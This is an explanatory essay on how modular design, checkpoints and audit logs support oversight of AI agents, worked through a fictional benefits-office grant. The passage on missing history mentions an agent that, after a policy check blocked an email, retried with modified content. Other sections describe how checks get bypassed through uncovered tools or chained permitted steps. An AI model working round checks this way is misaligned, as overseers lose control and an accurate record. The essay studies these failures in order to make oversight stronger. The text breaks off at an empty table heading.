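# Modular architecture and audit logging in deployed AI systems, and what they do and do not guarantee

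## What modules, audit logs and accountability are

Modular architecture means building a software system from separate parts, each with one task. Audit logging means keeping a time-ordered record of a system's actions so that other people can later establish what it did. Both come from ordinary software engineering and are decades older than today's AI systems. Organisations that deploy AI often cite them as evidence of good governance, usually along with automatic retries, in which the system repeats an operation that failed.

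These are features of how engineers built a system. To find out why the system made a wrong payment and who must correct it, someone outside the organisation needs to know what each feature does and under what conditions. This section defines the terms needed to explain that, and begins by distinguishing an AI model from the system in which an organisation runs it.

### The model and the system around it

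A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces text; by itself it cannot open a database or move money. Engineers let it act by surrounding it with ordinary program code called the harness. The harness calls the model and scans its output for tool calls, which are requests for an action outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. It carries out each request, feeds the result back to the model as new input, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. It usually writes the log as well. An agent is a model and a harness that together act on other systems through tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word the same way and treats testing an agent as testing the harness and the model together.

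*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, divides an AI system into eight layers, of which the model is one. Other layers determine what the model can read, when a proposed action is carried out, and which records survive an interruption. Choices in these layers change results. Liu cites an early demonstration with GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, whose score on a set of programming tasks rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when researchers put it in a loop that let it revise its work. A more recent test, WildClawBench, changes only the harness and keeps the tasks and files the same, and the result of a task can still change. Test results for a model are therefore weak evidence about a deployed system that uses it. Liu uses "AI system" only for the combination of model, harness and application that a user encounters, roughly as the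 EU's AI Act does. That system draws on data stores outside it, and people configure it and approve or refuse its proposals.

Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. Liu uses the term "agentic workflow" for a design in which developers fix the order of the steps in advance and call the model at set points. In other designs, the model picks its own next step within limits that the developers set. Many working systems mix the two. An investigator can read much of what must have happened in a fixed sequence from the program code, but needs a record of the particular run if the model chose the steps.

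### A constructed example: the hardship grant

The benefits office in this example is fictional. It pays a one-off hardship grant of 400 euros to households whose income is below a limit and that have not received the grant in the past twelve months. An AI agent assesses the applications and pays the grants.

The system has six components. Intake turns the web form into a numbered case. Document retrieval fetches payslips, bank statements and earlier decisions from the office's files. The model reads the case and proposes a decision. The rule check compares each proposed payment with the office's written rules. Payment sends instructions to the office's bank, and the log store keeps the entries the harness writes. A caseworker can approve or refuse any case that reaches her.

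One application leaves this log:

| Time | Component or person | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Intake | Opens a case for a grant of 400 euros |
| 09:03 | Document retrieval | Returns one payslip and one bank statement |
| 09:03 | Model | Requests payment of 400 euros |
| 09:03 | Rule check | Refers the case to a caseworker: payslip more than three months old |
| 11:40 | Caseworker | Approves |
| 11:41 | Payment | Sends the instruction to the bank; no answer |
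| 11:42 | Payment | Sends the instruction again; bank confirms |

The rule check is a checkpoint component. It sits outside the model, every payment must go through it, and it can allow the payment, block it or refer it to a person. The entry at 11:42 is a retry, a further attempt at an operation whose earlier attempt failed or got no answer. If the bank doesn't answer, either the instruction or the confirmation may have been lost. If only the confirmation was lost, the bank has already paid, and a second instruction could make it pay twice. A harness can guard against this with an idempotency key, an identifier that it sends with every attempt so that the receiving service carries out the request at most once.

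Oversight means people watching a system with the information, time and authority to correct or stop it. In this run, it could take place only at the caseworker's approval at 11:40. The log records that she approved, but not how long she looked or what was on her screen. A person who clicks "approve" may lack the information, the time or the authority to oversee the system.

### Components, interfaces and the separation of concerns

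A component, or module, is a part of a system with one task and a defined interface, which is the agreed form of its inputs and outputs. The office's rule check takes a case number, an amount and a few facts about the household, and returns "allow", "block" or "refer". The programmers of the payment component don't need to know anything else about it, and the office can rewrite its rules without changing the other components.

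This division is based on the separation of concerns. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the phrase in a letter quoted in his essay *On the role of scientific thought* (Dijkstra, 1974). He argued that people think better when they study one aspect of a program at a time, such as its correctness or efficiency, without forgetting the others. He called the separation useful "even if not perfectly possible". In the same essay he compared scientific disciplines to modules and said that each should have "a thin interface" to its neighbours, so that its practitioners need little detailed knowledge of other fields. Elsewhere he asked how the parts combine again after the separation, and took the question as a hint that dividing a large system well is not trivial. Dijkstra was writing about the work of designing and maintaining systems, not about blame. A clean division of tasks among programs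 need not match any division of responsibility among people.

Logging can also be kept separate from the rest of the code. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for AI agents, describes an audit component that wraps around each tool call and writes an entry before the call, after it, and whenever it fails. The code that makes a payment, for example, then contains no logging instructions. The pattern is built on an ordinary structured logger, so in such a design the audit log and the programmers' everyday log use the same underlying logging system.

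### Debugging logs, audit logs and audits

Debugging logs and audit logs are easy to confuse because they share the same underlying software. Programmers write a debugging log for themselves, to find faults. They decide what goes into it, change the format when it suits them and delete it when the fault is fixed. An audit log, also called an audit trail, is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that others can later establish what a system did. For the benefits office, a debugging log might include the response time of the bank's server and omit the caseworker's name, whereas an auditor would want the name and not the response time.

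*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a security paper on an open-source agent, argues that "ordinary debugging logs" serve investigators badly because agent failures often unfold over many steps. An investigator has to reconstruct how control passed from one step to the next and where a boundary failed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) likewise treats the sequence as the unit of harm: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which human it consulted and where the command ran. A single file can still serve as both a debugging aid and an audit log, which is how Liu describes the stored run of an agent, with its model responses, tool calls and results in order. Whether it works as an audit log depends on what it contains, how long it is kept and who can read it.

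Official definitions differ in what they require of a record. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *audit log* entry requires little more than a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. The *audit trail* entry includes a stricter version, in which the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events from beginning to result. Neither entry mentions protection against alteration. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes that protection in its definition. It also calls for the record to link technical facts, such as which version of a model was running, to people's decisions, such as who approved its release and on what conditions. An organisation that says it "logs everything" could have any of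 these definitions in mind.

NIST's *audit* entry describes an independent review and examination of records and activities to assess whether controls are adequate and whether an organisation followed its policies. The organisation may conduct the audit itself or have an outside party do it. A log provides material for the audit, but keeping a complete and accurate log does not mean that an audit has taken place.

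### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that writers on AI governance often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

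Their definitions make the claim almost true by construction, since an auditor can hardly reach a verdict without evidence. But they treat accountability as ending with the verdict, and the older sense of the word goes further. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get a wrong put right. He still requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely giving out information.

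Accountability in the full sense means that someone must answer for what a system did and can be made to bear consequences or put it right. The benefits office could publish its entire log, suitably anonymised, and still not be accountable in this sense, because, as Bovens says of transparency in general, openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A court could also order the office to repay an applicant because the office kept no records and cannot explain itself. Someone would then bear the consequences even though the system was never auditable, which is a reason to read Nian and colleagues' claim as one about reaching a well-founded verdict. Auditability makes it much more likely that the right party is held to account for the right reason.

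### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a statement that holds under named assumptions. In his 1974 essay, Dijkstra divided building a useful thing into two tasks: stating the properties that would make it meet a need, and "making a thing guaranteed to have the stated properties". An engineer's guarantee covers only the stated properties. If the office wrote down the wrong income limit, a perfect rule check will still enforce it.

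A guarantee depends on its assumptions. In the benefits office, every payment passes the rule check as long as the payment component accepts instructions only from the rule check and is the only holder of the bank account credentials. If an administrator keeps a second copy of those credentials, the guarantee fails even though the rule check still works.

The assumptions that matter most for a log concern who might cheat. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists several established ways of protecting a log and notes that each suits a different trust model, meaning a different set of assumptions about whom one can rely on. The cheat might be an outside intruder, a caseworker who wants to hide a mistake, or the office's own management, and a lock that keeps out the intruder does not stop the management, who have the key. Engineers call a log tamper-evident if a checker can detect a later change to a stored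 entry. But as Nian and colleagues point out, a digital signature on a finished record covers only the time after the signing. If the office signs its log at midnight, the signature will not reveal that someone altered the 11:40 a.m. entry at three that afternoon.

Protecting a log entry against later changes does not make it true. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the benefits office, the bank's own statement serves the same purpose as that database. It is an independent record, meaning a second account of the same run from a source that the harness does not control.

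### Four questions after a harm

Suppose the municipal audit office finds three months later that the household had already received the grant in the spring. Investigators then have four questions to answer: what happened, whether it was allowed, who is accountable for it, and whether they can trust the evidence. Nian and colleagues ask much the same questions but split the first into the action and its context, giving five dimensions of auditability.

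The log above shows only part of what happened. Document retrieval returned two documents, neither of which was an earlier decision, and the log does not record whether anything searched for one. Even a fuller log would give the sequence of events but not their causes, a limit that Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge of their own proposal.

Whether the payment was allowed depends on the rules in force that day and on facts about the run that the final log entry may omit. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email with human approval. The record leaves out that a policy check had first blocked a different email and that the agent had then retried with modified content. Without that history, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them.

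Several parties might have to answer. Under EU law, the provider is the party that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the party that uses it under its own authority. Here the office is the deployer, and the provider might be a software company that sold it the system. The caseworker also approved the case, possibly with no way of knowing about the earlier grant.

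The office under investigation also runs the log store, and its own staff administer it. An audit office that doesn't want to rely on the office's word can start with the bank's records, which will show whether 400 euros left the account that morning, and whether they left once or twice, but not what the caseworker saw before she approved the payment.

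## Separate components, and who answers for them

The benefits office can show the audit office a diagram of its six components and point to the rule check, which sits between the model and the payments. How much the diagram should reassure the audit office depends on why the system was divided that way. Programmers separate components to make software easier to change and to stop one part of a system from doing things it shouldn't. A system can achieve the first purpose without achieving the second. The classic statements of both ideas date from 1972.

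### Modules that hide decisions

Programmers were already splitting large programs into modules when Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked where to divide them. His example was a small program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious design makes input, rotation, sorting, and output separate modules. All of them depend on how the program stores the lines in memory, so changing the storage format means changing every module. Parnas's alternative has a separate storage module, which the others call to get a character or a word, so a new format affects only that module.

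Parnas's general rule was that each module should hide a design decision from the rest, especially one likely to change. The benefits office has mostly divided its system by the steps of handling an application, the method he argued against, and this could cause problems when the income limit rises. If only the rule check contains the limit, someone changes one number. But if the limit is also in the model's written instructions and on the web form, someone has to remember to update all three, and until then the model may propose refusals that the rules no longer support.

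Parnas described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", but by responsibility he meant a programmer's share of the work. On his account, a good module reveals as little as possible about its inner workings, which can hinder an investigator. For example, a rule check that returns only "refer" fits his account, but an auditor can't tell from that output which rule applied.

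He also observed that two programs with quite different modules could be identical in their runnable form. The boundaries would then exist only in the source code and the division of labour. That does no harm if the aim is easy maintenance, but a boundary meant to prevent a wrong payment has to exist while the program runs.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that a legitimate user might write a program to reach files he had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the remedy an expert panel favoured, the reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the current user may do. The panel set three conditions for it, and these also apply to the benefits office with little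 adjustment.

| Condition | The panel's reason | What would break it at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | If someone can alter the check, its answers are worthless | The model has a tool that can edit the rules |
| Always invoked | Any program that skips the check has to be as trustworthy as the check itself | Another tool can also reach the bank |
| Small enough to analyse and test completely | Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case | The office replaces its written rules with a second language model |

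The panel thought that no commercial system of its day met these conditions. In one system it examined, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended that check while the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Any checking during that time was left to the operating system, which, with its supporting software, contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

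The panel also had little faith in teams that test a system by trying to break into it. Such teams had always succeeded so far, and the panel wrote that if one ever failed, the system's security would be unknown.

A reference monitor also depends on reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The panel saw no way to certify that nobody had planted a hidden entrance in the underlying software when the manufacturer maintained it. An office that buys its harness from a supplier has much the same problem.

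Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check the authority for every access to every object. Separation of privilege requires two keys for a sensitive action, preferably held by different people, so that one error or one dishonest person isn't enough to authorize it. Fail-safe defaults require the system to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the mechanism to be small, because ordinary use doesn't reveal its faults, since users rarely attempt access that should be denied.

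Their glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and calls it "the unit of accountability". Several people or programs can share one principal. If the agent, the night-time batch program and three caseworkers all use the same login at the bank, the bank's records will attribute everything they do to that login, and no amount of logging at the bank can show which of them did what.

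### A checkpoint between the model and the payment tool

In the hardship grant run, the rule check first receives the model's request from the harness as structured data containing the name of the payment tool, the amount, the case number and the account. The rule check also needs facts about the household, which should come from the office's own records. If the model's request supplied the income figure, the model would be providing both the claim and the evidence for it.

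Even then, the check can only use the data it receives, so a twelve-month rule cannot account for a payment missing from that data.

The rule check then decides whether to allow the payment, block it or refer it. It compares the amount with the fixed 400 euros, the income with the limit and the date of the payslip with the permitted age. A missing fact should lead to a referral or a block, in line with the fail-safe default. If the office's programmers instead wrote the check to stop a payment only when it finds a reason to, it would treat an empty field for earlier grants as if there had been none.

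The rule check then records the request, the facts it used, the version of the rules and the result. It should do this before any money moves. If the system writes the entry only after a successful payment, there will be no record of blocked requests or of payments interrupted by a crash.

This time the result was a referral, and the caseworker approved it two hours and 37 minutes later. The log shows no second rule check after her approval, so her click alone seems to have been enough. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in a software layer that starts agents and carries out their actions. In that layer, human approval is one condition among several and can't make up for a missing permission. The software also rechecks, at the moment of action, conditions that may have changed. For certain transfers of sensitive data, a person's release applies to one exact item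 and one recipient, and works only once.

The office could adopt all of this. The caseworker would then approve a payment of 400 euros to a specific account, and her approval would send the case back through the rule check. If another payment to the same household had gone out during those two hours, the check could still catch it. The payment would need both her approval and the second check, whereas now her approval alone releases it.

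### The Aegis measurements

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a checkpoint that works with 14 agent frameworks. Before a tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text from all the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. On these figures, delay is a poor reason to leave out a checkpoint, although calls held for a reviewer take much longer.

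Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test set before they had any effect outside the system. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the attacks, whereas a real attacker chooses them after studying the defence. Even if the 48 were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The result is also not an outside evaluation, since Aojie Yuan, a joint first author of *Auditable Agents*, appears to be the lead author of the Aegis paper as well.

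The false-positive rate was 1.2%, or six of 500 harmless calls, but an agent makes several calls for each case. If an application needs six calls and the errors are independent, about 7% of applications would have at least one false alarm. It is hard to say whether the rate would hold for a benefits office, since the harmless calls in the test were things like database queries, file reads and text processing.

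These tests also don't cover the error that occurred with the hardship grant. Aegis scans the content of a call for signs of danger, and a correctly formed payment of 400 euros to a household that has already received its grant contains none. Only a rule about grants, applied using the right data, can stop this payment.

### What separation buys

Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook according to which maintainers of a modular system could trace its errors to particular modules. The benefits office can expect some of this. If the bank paid out 4,000 euros, the log entries at each interface, if there are any, would show where the extra zero first appeared. Widder and Nafus (2022) briefly review the wider evidence on modular software in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and point out that it is mixed. Some studies found modular software easier to repair, while others found that too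 many small modules introduce errors of their own, and some researchers blame the interfaces between modules.

Easier testing is a clearer gain. The office can run the rule check on several thousand past cases without the model and compare the results with the correct answers. It can number each version of the rules, so that a later reader can tell which version applied on a given day. It can also replace the model with a newer one without changing the rules. None of this makes the model easier to verify, but it means the office can be sure that no automatic payment exceeds 400 euros without verifying the model.

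Separate components can also have separate permissions. The model has no bank credentials. Document retrieval can read the files but not change them, and the payment component can send money but has no access to payslips. A fault in document retrieval can therefore mislead the model and the caseworker, but it can't move money by itself.

The same goes for the log store, where the harness and the rule check can add entries but the model has no tool to write or delete anything. Zhang also distinguishes records from permissions, in that a record can be used to explain a decision but never to authorise an action. If a payment component looked in the log for the word "approved" before paying, for example, anyone who could write to the log could pay themselves.

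Zhang also acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter the records. Keeping the log away from the model protects it from the model but not from the office's own staff, so an investigator needs an independent record to check on them.

### Where separation fails

It is hard to ensure that a check is always invoked. *AEGIS* (2026), a different system from the one of the same name above, limits the resources an agent can use through its tools. It looks for a stored description of the tool before applying its limits, and if there is none, its policy does not cover the request. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's default, the system would refuse such a request.

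The benefits office could make a similar mistake without changing the rule check. Suppose it later gives the agent a tool for sending files to other organisations, and the bank also accepts payment instructions as uploaded files. The agent could then make payments in two ways, and the rule check would cover only one. Zhang places the check at the operation that accesses the resource because a confirmation step around one tool doesn't cover another tool that reaches the same account. Even Zhang's design has an exception, a read-only inspection of a code repository that runs before the ordinary permission check. Zhang discloses this, so readers can judge whether it matters.

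Components can also affect one another through shared data. Nian and colleagues mention agents that serve several users from one common memory, where information from one user's task can end up in another's without an attacker. At the benefits office, a caseworker might tell the agent to accept a landlord's letter in place of a payslip for one household. If the agent stores that as a general note, it may apply the exception to the next forty households. Every request to the rule check will look normal, and the cause will be in a memory that no interface exposes.

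Some harms consist entirely of permitted steps. Zhang's threat model includes someone inducing an agent to combine actions that are each plausible but dangerous together. An agent can also do this by accident. For example, the agent might correct a household's address, open a new case for what now looks like a new household, and request 400 euros. The office allows all three actions. If the twelve-month rule identifies households by address, the payment will pass.

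A checkpoint can handle some of these sequences if it keeps a history. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids an agent from making an outside network call after it has read a certain class of data, unless something has cleaned the data first. But someone has to anticipate the sequence and write the rule.

The diagram shows the model as one box, a single trained network with no internal interfaces that reads the payslip, works out the income and settles on a proposal. Parnas could separate the decisions in a program because people had made them one at a time, but nobody assigned separate parts of the network to payslips and eligibility. If the model mistakes net pay for gross, its request has the same form as a correct one. A developer who rewrites the instructions to fix the error may also change how the model treats bank statements, and will only find out by testing.

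A checkpoint on payments also checks only payments. If the model wrongly decides that a household doesn't qualify, it never calls the payment tool, so the rule check never runs. For someone who needed the grant, that may well be the more serious error. The office could check refusals too, but it has to decide to do so, and a diagram with a checkpoint in front of the bank doesn't show that there is a decision to make. Zhang makes the related point that a blocked request is evidence that the system denied one particular action, not that the agent had no other way to achieve the same effect.

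### Developers and the next person in the chain

Every component may meet its specification, and the household may still get money it wasn't due, or none when it was due some. Someone then has to answer for the whole system. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners about how far they thought their own responsibility went. The group included machine-learning engineers, researchers, system integrators and project managers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They readily accepted that AI systems can do harm, but nearly always saw preventing it as a job for someone outside their own team.

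The interviewees' answers depended on where they worked in the chain from research to finished product. A researcher with a general method for improving models saw no misuse that worried him beyond what people could do with any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer goes on to make gun barrels. Further along the chain, an engineer who had assembled a translation demo from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the framework because he hadn't built it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

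Responses were more mixed closer to the user. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme managers between him and the customers. But he worried about his company's reputation, distrusted the platform it depended on, and described how the company vetted its buyers.

Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity. They argue that engineers learn to work on one part and treat the others as finished goods, and that this habit extends from other people's code to the people the code affects. The interviews show convincingly that practitioners talk this way, but they are weaker evidence that modular design is the cause. Widder and Nafus recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, had no comparison group that worked without modules, and name the profit motive as another influence. The research also dates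 from 2022, before most companies had deployed agents that act through tools.

The man with the pipe-making equipment also has a point, because nobody who writes a general-purpose library can foresee a hardship grant in one municipality. The problem arises when everyone passes the question along and the last party can't answer it. The translation engineer assigns final responsibility to the client, which here is a benefits office that can't look inside the model and may not know what to ask its supplier.

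Companies that buy from one another have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see of the others in its chain. Suppliers beyond that horizon may have shaped the outcome, but a company can't demand an explanation from a supplier it doesn't know about. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, model such chains as networks of suppliers and buyers. They show in two case studies that explanations can become distorted as companies pass them on, and that a base model developer's choices affect the products that others build on the model. If the harness company tells the office why the model proposed a payment, it may be passing on an explanation it has misunderstood.

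### Duties by contract

A good counterargument is that modularity makes responsibility clearer, because every boundary between components can have a contract behind it. An interface specifies what each side must supply, so it's also a natural place to attach a legal duty. For example, two companies that have agreed on the form of a payment instruction can also agree on who pays when an instruction is wrong.

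Suppose three companies supply the benefits office. One runs the model, another provides the harness with its rule check, and a third makes the payments. Each sees a different part of the run.

| Company | Its records can show | Its records cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The text it received and the model's output | Whether a payment followed |
| Harness company | Tool calls, results of the rule check, the caseworker's approval | What happened inside the model, or whether the money arrived |
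| Payment company | Instructions, amounts, accounts and times | Why the office wanted to pay |

The contracts help establish who is responsible if the bank account shows two payments of 400 euros on the same morning. The harness company has promised to send every repeat of an instruction with the same idempotency key, and the payment company has promised to pay only once per key. The keys the payment company received will show which company broke its promise.

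They do much worse with the grant that the household had received in the spring. The model company promised a service that returns text, and it provided one. The harness company promised to apply the office's rules to the documents in the case, and it did. The payment company carried out a valid instruction. If no specification required a search for earlier decisions, all three companies kept their contracts, and the office that accepted the specifications is responsible for the omission. This seems fair, since the office chose to automate the grant. It also means that the people best placed to notice the gap, who had built such systems before, had no duty to look for it.

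A change of model is an intermediate case. The model company may install a new version that reads payslips less accurately, while the interface stays the same and the harness keeps working. The office has a claim if its contract requires notice of new versions or sets a standard of accuracy. Otherwise the office has to show that the model company should have foreseen the effect on one customer's payslips, and it probably can't.

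The household is not a party to any of these contracts. It can complain to the office, and the office can then try to recover its losses from the suppliers. Any legal duties that providers and deployers have regardless of their contracts are a separate matter.

Enforcing a contract also requires evidence. Nian and colleagues observe that when several vendors run parts of a system, each may hold only part of the trace, leaving nobody with all of it. The contracts therefore also have to specify which log entries each company keeps, how long it keeps them, who may see them, and which identifier connects them.

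### Identity and trace identifiers between companies

The three companies keep separate logs, with different clocks and different ways of numbering events. The usual way to link the logs is a trace identifier, a random number that the harness generates for the whole run when the application arrives. Each operation in the run also gets its own number and a record of the operation that called it. The harness attaches the run's number and the current operation's number to each request it sends. The payment company records both numbers with its own log entry and attaches the run's number to any further requests. An investigator can later collect the entries with the same trace identifier from all three logs and arrange them as a tree, with each operation under its caller.

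The web standard W3C Trace Context sets the format of these numbers, and a companion standard called Baggage lets a sender attach further labels. Kube Agentic Networking, a group within Kubernetes, a project for running software across many machines, proposes using such a label to identify the user who delegated authority to the agent. It isn't obvious whom the label should name for the hardship grant. The applicant started the run, and the head of the office authorised the agent. No caseworker had seen the case when the model requested the payment at 09:03.

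A label of this kind is only text, and any sender can fill it in. To confirm who is calling, the payment company needs a credential it can verify, such as a token issued by a trusted identity service. A trace identifier shows which events belong together and a token shows that the caller had permission, but neither establishes who started the action. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party tool to fetch data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent assigned the task. Aegis has the same limit, since it records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of delegation.

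Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, though a single user can account for many downloads. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe welcomes the protocol's new support for managing agents' access through a company's central identity service, but objects that MCP still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging.

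The complaint about tracing is too strong for the release it concerns, the version of 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), this version standardises the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that software from different makers can recognise them. A trace that begins in the user's application can then follow a tool call to the server and on to whatever the server calls. But the proposal behind this convention only specifies the format for passing trace data along, and doesn't require anyone to send any. The protocol's official changelog lists the convention among the minor changes.

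Duraphe's criticism holds up better on logging. The same release deprecates the protocol's own logging feature in favor of general-purpose tools, though the feature will keep working for at least a year. Neither change determines what a company must record about a tool call or how long it must keep the record.

Other changes in the release affect which records an investigator can match. Every request now carries the name and version of the calling software. Previously, the two sides exchanged these only at the start of a session. The change helps an investigator who finds a single entry out of context, although the caller supplies its own name. The protocol has also dropped the session identifier that used to connect a series of calls. If the connection breaks before a response arrives, the client must resend the call as a new request with a new number. An investigator therefore can't tell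 from the request numbers that two payment instructions were attempts at the same payment. A trace identifier could place them in the same run, if the harness sent one and the payment company kept it.

Companies don't do this automatically. Langfuse, which makes software for tracing AI applications, says in its documentation that the two ends of an MCP connection produce separate traces unless a developer links them. It suggests leaving them separate when different teams manage the two ends, as is the case with the benefits office and its suppliers. That may be sensible for everyday maintenance, but it means the audit office has to match entries by amount and time of day.

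The model company may be outside this arrangement. MCP connects an application to its tools, but a harness usually calls the model through the model company's own interface. The office would have to ask that company separately whether it accepts a trace identifier, stores it with the request, and will release the matching entry months later.

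## What a complete log must record

Even if the model company releases its log entry for the hardship grant, the entry may not include the fact the audit office needs. An organisation that says it "logs everything" has logged the events its programmers thought of, in the detail they chose, and whether that is enough depends on what someone later asks.

A log can be complete only for a particular list of questions, and someone has to write that list before anything goes wrong. The audit office wants to know whether one household was entitled to 400 euros. An ombudsman might ask whether caseworkers approve almost everything the agent proposes, which the log of a single run can't show. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital system where follow-up on abnormal test results declines after doctors start using an AI system to draft their notes. Its safety reviewers need to know which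 version drafted the notes and how often doctors accepted a draft with few changes.

### Five dimensions, measured on the hardship grant

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the parts of the verdict an auditor must reach, and they give each dimension two measures.

| Dimension | Measures | Result for the hardship grant log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action | 7 of 8 actions; 1 of 4 fields for the approval |
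| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the log; how much of the run the missing phases took up | 7 of 8 phases; 157 of 160 minutes missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules the log can settle; delay before the log could reveal a violation | 1 of 4 rules; no delay to measure, since the log reveals no violation |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | For the payment, 1 of 4 links |
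| Evidence integrity | Strength of protection against later changes, on a four-level scale; time needed to check it | Lowest level, if staff can edit entries unnoticed |

These results depend on some assumptions about the run. Suppose the harness did search for earlier grants at 09:03, the archive did not respond within ten seconds, and the harness continued. If the harness logs only successful searches, the log contains seven of the eight actions. To reconstruct the approval, an auditor would need the time, the person, the amount and the account, but its log entry contains only the time. The log does well on the first measure of action recoverability and badly on the second.

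The one missing phase of the eight is the caseworker's review, which took up nearly the whole run. The review is counted here from the referral to her approval because the log doesn't record when she opened the case.

Under the four rules, cases with an old payslip go to a caseworker, income must be below the limit, the household must have received no grant in the past twelve months, and an authorised caseworker must approve each referred case. The log shows only whether the rule about old payslips was followed. It does not record the household's income, the search for earlier grants or the caseworker's name.

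The measured delay ends when the log first contains enough information to reveal a violation, even if nobody has read it. If the harness had logged the spring grant, the delay would have been close to zero, even though the audit office arrived three months later.

For the payment, the chain of responsibility runs from the payment component back through the caseworker and the model to the applicant. Nian and colleagues measure a chain's length by counting only the unbroken part, starting from whatever carried out the action. This chain breaks at the unnamed caseworker, so the entry for the model's request doesn't count.

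A run is auditable under their definition if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They give no guidance on where to set these thresholds, and acknowledge that they haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system using all five dimensions. The share of rules that can be checked from the log also gives every rule equal weight, so an office with twenty rules could score 95% and still be unable to check the one about earlier grants.

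### A missing field makes a rule undecidable

The definition covers only rules that a program can check, such as one requiring a user's approval before a certain tool runs. Checking a log against a rule gives one of three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the log. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if checking it requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains.

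The proof takes two steps. Let *F* be the set of fields the rule needs, and *R* the set of all fields the log preserves about the steps relevant to the rule. A program can reach a verdict only if *F* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every field in *F* is also in *R*. If *R* lacks even one field in *F*, the program cannot reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result.

Suppose the office's rule is "no payment without prior approval". Checking the literal rule requires a record of the approval, the payment, the time of each and a case number that connects them. The log has an approval at 11:40 and a payment instruction at 11:41, so the office complied with the literal rule. But the office presumably means approval by someone with the authority to give it, in which case *F* also includes the approver's identity. The log identifies the approver only as "caseworker", and more entries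 on server load and response times would not make the rule decidable. Adding the caseworker's staff number to each approval would fix the problem for future cases, but not for this one.

The proposition concerns only the log. If the duty roster shows that only one caseworker was at work that morning, the audit office can probably establish who approved the payment. The proposition is also too strict for rules with several parts. If a rule requires an amount of at most 400 euros and an authorised approver, a payment of 4,000 euros breaks it whoever approved it. The office can avoid this problem by checking each part as a separate rule.

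Other rules need judgement. If the office may waive the income limit in "exceptional circumstances", a program can check whether an authorised person recorded a waiver, but not whether the circumstances were exceptional. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. The log can at least preserve the reasons the caseworker gave, so that another person can judge them.

### A good log entry for the grant decision

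A better log would have an entry like this for the decision to pay:

| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
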